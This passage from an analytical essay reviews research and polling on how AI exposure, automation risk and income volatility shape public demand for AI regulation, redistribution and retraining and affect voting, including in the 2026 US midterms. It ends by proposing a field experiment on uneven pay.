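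Support for a halt also depends on what would be halted. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a poll in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. One poll covered by a technology news site is thin evidence, and the question does not tie the opposition to jobs.

### The theory that people at risk want insurance

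Political scientists have usually explained these demands with the risk-insurance framework, as Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) call it in *Rage Against the Machine?* In this framework, a new technology makes some people feel more likely to lose their jobs, so they support policies that would pay out if they did.

Suppose 5 percent of workers lose their jobs each year, and a program pays each of them $20,000. Every worker pays $1,000 in tax to cover the cost.

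expected gain = chance of losing the job × $20,000 − $1,000

Under the program, a worker with a 10 percent chance of losing their job gains an average of $1,000 a year, while one with a 2 percent chance loses an average of $600. Most people should want the program even if they lose money on average, because a layoff hurts much more than the tax. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who earns $48,000 and would otherwise have $20,000 to live on after a layoff should support the program if their chance of a layoff is above about 1.8 percent.

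The worker whose pay alternates between $5,200 and $2,800 would get nothing from this program while the job lasts. If the job is otherwise safe, the theory predicts this worker will oppose the program, however uneven the pay. A payment in slack months would help this worker, but surveys usually ask about benefits for the unemployed, so weak support for those benefits among people with uneven pay wouldn't mean they were content with it.

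Older research on automation partly supports the theory. In most of the studies that Haslberger and colleagues review, people at more risk from technology were more supportive of benefits or redistribution. Only a handful found the same for retraining. Experiments give the theory less support. In Spain, telling people about the risks of new technology made them want to slow the technology down, but it didn't make them want more compensation. Another series of experiments changed people's beliefs about automation but not which policies they favored.

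### Using AI, or working for it

Haslberger and colleagues had people use ChatGPT because they thought that reading about a technology might be too weak a test. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. They randomly assigned about half to do three tasks with ChatGPT and the rest to do them without it. The tasks were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were and answering questions about a difficult passage.

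Using ChatGPT made people 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as good for themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a threat or want the government to limit it. It didn't make them more afraid of losing their jobs to technology. Yet they became more supportive of government retraining and placed themselves further left on a 0-to-10 left-right scale. Support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs also rose, but those effects were only borderline significant.

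The researchers attributed this to concern for other people, the sociotropic motive that Colantone and Stanig saw in the Brexit vote. People who found the tool useful expected to do fine themselves but thought others might not.

Results for smaller groups fit the insurance theory better than the average does. Among women, 13 percent of those who worked without ChatGPT feared losing a job to someone better with technology, against 7 percent of those who used it, and the users were less supportive of unemployment benefits by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Among men, 8 percent of non-users and 10 percent of users had this fear, and the users were more supportive of benefits by about 0.3 points. Among people without a degree, 6 percent of non-users and 14 percent of users had this fear, and their views on social policy moved further than graduates' did. These groups are small, so the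 results are only a hint that self-interest mattered.

The evidence for the leftward shift is weaker than the evidence for the rise in support for retraining. People rated their own politics after answering questions about social policy, so some may have wanted their rating to match the answers they had just given. The abstract of the published version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), reports more support for policies such as retraining but doesn't mention a shift to the left. The experiment also dates from July 2023, when ChatGPT could do much less than current AI systems and only 30 percent of the participants used it weekly.

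Seeing AI do their own work seems to affect workers' support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from a 2025 experiment that showed workers a video of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation.

A field experiment in early 2023 put people in a position closer to that of a cashier whose shifts depend on software. Researchers hired about 1,500 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some got a $3 task, designed to be more attractive, and others got a $1 task. The two tasks involved the same work, and the researchers assigned them at random, but they told some workers that an algorithm had chosen and others that a member of staff had.

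Workers who dealt with the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. Several days later, though, their views on letting algorithms make government decisions, such as granting parole or allocating food stamps, were no different from other workers' views. That was true even of those the algorithm had turned down for the better-paid task.

This is evidence against the idea that uneven pay will turn people against AI once they know that software causes it. Almost three-quarters of the workers assigned by the algorithm correctly identified it afterwards, but their views on policy didn't change. However, the loss was a one-time $2, and the questions were about algorithms in government, not rules for employers. Someone who loses $300 a month because of scheduling software might react differently.

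### Exposed workers and expected losers

In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall (2026) used survey and experimental data from Western Europe and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. Lall's explanation is that exposed workers tend to expect AI to raise their income without a matching rise in the risk to their jobs. In the insurance example, such a worker would gain little from the program and pay a tax for it. The August 2025 version of the paper reported the same pattern as the July 2026 revision.

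This does not necessarily contradict the British experiment, which measured a change rather than comparing occupations. Suppose 45 percent of people in exposed jobs support more redistribution, against 55 percent in other jobs, partly because exposed jobs pay more. If using AI then raised support in the exposed jobs by 3 points, to 48 percent, exposed workers would still be less supportive than other workers.

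That can't be the whole explanation, because Lall also ran an experiment. The two studies also measure different demands, since the most reliable result in the British experiment is about retraining, while Lall's main finding is about redistribution. An exposed worker who expects to do well might happily pay for other people's training and still not want higher taxes to fund benefits.

People's expectations also vary within occupations. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) reports a representative British survey in which 10 percent of workers expected to gain from AI and 24 percent expected to lose out. The two groups had similar support for redistribution but differed in their views on immigration and on investment in education and training. The usual measures of occupational exposure did not explain these patterns.

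If people mainly wanted insurance for themselves, the expected losers should have favored redistribution more than the winners did. Concern for others could explain why they didn't, since it would raise support among the winners. But winners and losers may differ in income, age and education, which could hide an effect of fear on support for redistribution.

### When politicians talk about AI

Battiston and colleagues tested whether politicians could gain from talking about automation and AI. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly showed people an optimistic, balanced or pessimistic statement on the topic, written as if by a politician, or no statement. The pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. People could then offer to sign one of three Change.org petitions, each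 matching one of the statements.

| | No statement | Effect of optimistic statement (points) | Effect of balanced statement (points) | Effect of pessimistic statement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gave job losses as an argument | | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | not significant |

The researchers conclude that politicizing AI shifts opinions but makes people less willing to act. This holds for the optimistic and balanced statements, but the pessimistic statement, which is closest to a campaign about AI taking jobs, did not change people's willingness to sign. A politician using it would increase support for intervention but not the number of people willing to act.

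Evidence on real engagement is weaker. Only about 3 percent of the sample signed a petition on the website, and the researchers couldn't match those signatures to the statements people had read. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one.

The statements also did little to steer people toward one of the four demands over the others. Each statement, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, redistribution, and education and training. The clearest difference was in support for taxing robots, which was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. None of the statements changed people's estimates of their own risk of losing their jobs, which again suggests that they were thinking about other people.

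The effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later. The experiment tested only one speech, so it can't show what happens when a campaign repeats its message for months.

### Comparing the results

Support for AI regulation didn't vary significantly by occupation in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States (Lundgren and Tallberg, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Support was strong in every country. It rose with age, education and income, and was higher among people who saw AI as risky.

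Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether AI requires regulation in general. They suggest that worry about job losses is broadly shared, which may be right, but people might want regulation because of AI's use in war or policing. They also had people choose between pairs of invented regulations. In the pooled results, proposals that put safety ahead of innovation had a 12-point advantage, about four times the gap between government and private regulation. For AI at work, people had no clear preference between rules set by the government and rules set by companies.

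| Study | Groups compared | Rules on AI | Income protection | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haslberger and colleagues | People who used ChatGPT and people who didn't | Less support | Slightly more (borderline) | More |
| Lall | More and less exposed occupations | – | Less support | – |
| Green and colleagues | Expected losers and winners | – | Similar | Different |
| Battiston and colleagues | Readers of a pessimistic statement and of none | Slightly more (borderline) | Slightly more | Slightly more (borderline) |
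| Lundgren and Tallberg | Occupations | No clear difference | – | – |

Much of the conflict comes from treating these findings as answers to the same question. Finding a chatbot useful for an hour makes people less supportive of limits on AI, while hearing a politician warn about job losses makes them more supportive of intervention. An occupation's exposure to AI reflects both experiences and everything else about its workers, including their pay.

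Haslberger and colleagues ran their survey eight months after ChatGPT's release, and Lundgren and Tallberg ran theirs more than two years later, when many more people had used AI at work. The insurance theory could therefore have failed in 2023 because few people felt at risk yet. If so, support for income protection should grow as more people feel at risk, but testing that would require asking the same people the same questions every year.

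### The parties

A Gallup panel of American workers showed no significant difference through 2025 between Democrats and Republicans in how they saw the risk of losing their jobs to AI (Bloom and Makridis 2026, *The Politics of AI*). By the first quarter of 2026, a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened.

Different jobs don't seem to explain the partisan gap in perceived risk, though they do explain the gap in AI use. In the same quarter, 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work. That difference became insignificant after Bloom and Makridis controlled for education, and reversed after they also controlled for occupation and industry. Party politics may be starting to shape how people see the danger to their jobs, but the gap in perceived risk appeared in a single quarter and could shrink again.

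The parties were much further apart on AI's risks in general by September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called those risks very serious.

Neither party has gained a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, yet Democrats had gained surprisingly little from his unpopularity.

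### AI exposure and the 2024 vote

Places where many jobs are exposed to AI tend to vote Democratic. In the Brookings report *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) combined data on how people use Anthropic's Claude with each county's mix of occupations. They gave uses that hand over a whole task twice the weight of uses that assist a person. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and those 62 had 75 percent of the group's population.

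This mostly reflects where office workers live, as the Brookings researchers acknowledge, and doesn't show that AI changed anyone's vote. Areas hit by Chinese imports were able to shift far to the right because many of their voters were open to switching parties, but in San Francisco or Manhattan, even a large backlash among office workers would probably change few results. AI is more likely to affect results in Arizona and Georgia, which were swing states in 2024 and are among the 15 most exposed states.

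A study of votes themselves comes from Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*. They used millions of online job advertisements to measure how much of each county's demand for workers came from AI jobs, and compared the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. A county that is booming may attract both AI jobs and Democratic voters, so they used a shift-share design, which predicts each county's exposure from its mix of occupations and a change that affected the whole country:

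predicted exposure = sum over occupations of (county's share of the occupation × national change in that occupation)

The national change here was the surge in AI after ChatGPT's release. Suppose the surge raised AI hiring by 5 points in software jobs and 1 point in accounting. A county with 4 percent of its workers in software and 2 percent in accounting would score 0.04 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.22. A county with 1 percent in software and 2 percent in accounting would score 0.07.

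A one standard deviation increase in AI demand, or about 0.1 percent in the share of vacancies, raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds. The researchers attribute the effect partly to moderate voters rewarding the party in power for a good local economy and partly to AI jobs attracting graduates, who lean Democratic.

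The direction of these effects is plausible, but their size probably isn't, given such a small change in hiring. They are more than three times the 1-point shift that Autor and colleagues linked to 16 years of Chinese imports. The results held after controlling for robots, imports and the pandemic, but counties with a lot of software workers differ from others in many ways, and the evidence covers only one election.

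The study is also about AI creating jobs, so it can't show how people vote when AI takes jobs away. And because a Democrat was president, it is hard to tell whether voters were rewarding the left or the party in office. If the economic part of the effect is a reward for incumbents, AI hiring under a Republican president should help Republicans. The researchers limit their argument to presidential elections, so the next good test will be in 2028.

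### Jobs and pay in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, in large part because of economic frustration. CBS News (2026) exit polls found that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats in House races, as did people who called inflation a hardship and people who said their finances were worse than two years earlier.

The economy was also the top issue in the AP Voter Poll, chosen by about 4 in 10 voters. Most voters were concerned about gas and grocery prices (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). The poll surveyed about 80,000 voters across all 50 states (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

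None of this makes it an election about AI and jobs. Higher grocery prices reduce people's purchasing power whether or not they have steady pay or fear a layoff. A question about finances over two years also misses monthly swings in income, as yearly income data do.

Campaign advertising focused much more on the technology industry than on jobs. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants Democrats to campaign against the industry, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding the industry to account. The most common theme tied technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Other themes listed in the introduction include AI's dangers, the denial of health coverage and the protection of children, but not layoffs or unsteady pay. The group has an interest in showing that this message works,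 and the advertisements show what campaigns expected to persuade voters, not whether they did.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were AI "boosters." That figure alone doesn't show that supporting AI hurt them, because most of the Republicans who won may also have been boosters. The ratings also show that the two parties' lawmakers had similar average views on AI's effects on jobs and the economy and differed sharply only on data centers. This makes it hard for voters to express a preference on AI and work by choosing one party over the other.

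### Data centers are a separate grievance

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters in the CBS exit polls, though not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans were also opposed and still mainly voted Republican.

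In the 2026 midterms, Democrats who took hard lines on data centers ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

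Some voters could also vote directly on data centers, though PBS News noted that regulating them wasn't on most ballots. In *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, Mansoor (2026) reported that voters supported measures to block data centers, emphasizing the centers' water use and heat. These complaints, like the cost-of-living theme in campaign advertisements, aren't about jobs or pay.

These votes show demand for a halt to building but are only weak evidence of demand for income protection. Someone can use AI every day at work and still object to a data center nearby. A local ban also does nothing for a cashier whose shifts depend on scheduling software, because that software can run on servers in another state. A ban may reduce pressure on local electricity bills, which would help a household in a month of low income, but that is unrelated to AI's effects on pay.

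Some voters probably used these measures to express a general dislike of AI, including fear for their jobs, but the results alone can't show how many. To find out, pollsters would need to ask people who voted for a ban whether they would have accepted the data center if it had lowered their bills and used no local water.

### An experiment on uneven pay

No study described here separates the political effect of uneven income from the effect of fearing job loss. The survey questions are about losing a job or about AI in general, and the election studies compare places. A cashier with erratic hours may want more protection because the hours are hard to live with, or because they look like a sign that the job will soon disappear.

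An experiment could separate the two by changing one at a time. Researchers would need several large employers that schedule hourly staff with software, and would randomly assign workers to one of four groups:

| | Usual protection against layoffs | Six months' pay if laid off within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Usual monthly pay | Comparison group | Safer job only |
| Same yearly pay in equal monthly amounts | Steadier pay only | Both |

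With equal payments, the worker on alternating pay would receive $4,000 every month. The employer would hold back $1,200 in each high month and add it in each low one, advancing the money if the year began with a low month. Total pay for the same hours wouldn't change, so any effect would come from steadier pay. The layoff payment would make losing the job less frightening without changing monthly pay.

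Researchers would ask about each of the four demands separately, before the experiment and again a year later. They would also ask about payments for lost hours, which ordinary questions on unemployment benefits miss, and about how likely people thought a layoff was. The layoff question is needed because steadier pay might make people less afraid of losing their jobs, and researchers would have to report any political effect of that reduced fear separately from the rest of the effect.

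Researchers could also tell a random half of the workers in each group that software sets their hours. If this made workers with uneven pay, but not those with equal monthly pay, want rules on AI, it would support the idea that income volatility matters politically once people know its source.

The number of workers needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the usual rule of thumb is:

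people in each half ≈ 4 ÷ (difference)²

A study would need about 3,200 people, half of them with steadier pay, to detect a 5-point difference. Assigning whole stores instead of individuals would stop coworkers from comparing paychecks but would require more people. Asking the same questions beforehand would reduce the number of people needed, because researchers could adjust for differences that existed from the start.

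A few large retailers could supply that many workers, so the experiment could show whether uneven pay makes people want different policies on AI. It probably could not show whether uneven pay changes who wins elections, because detecting a half-point change in support for a party, the size imagined earlier for hourly workers, would take about 320,000 people.
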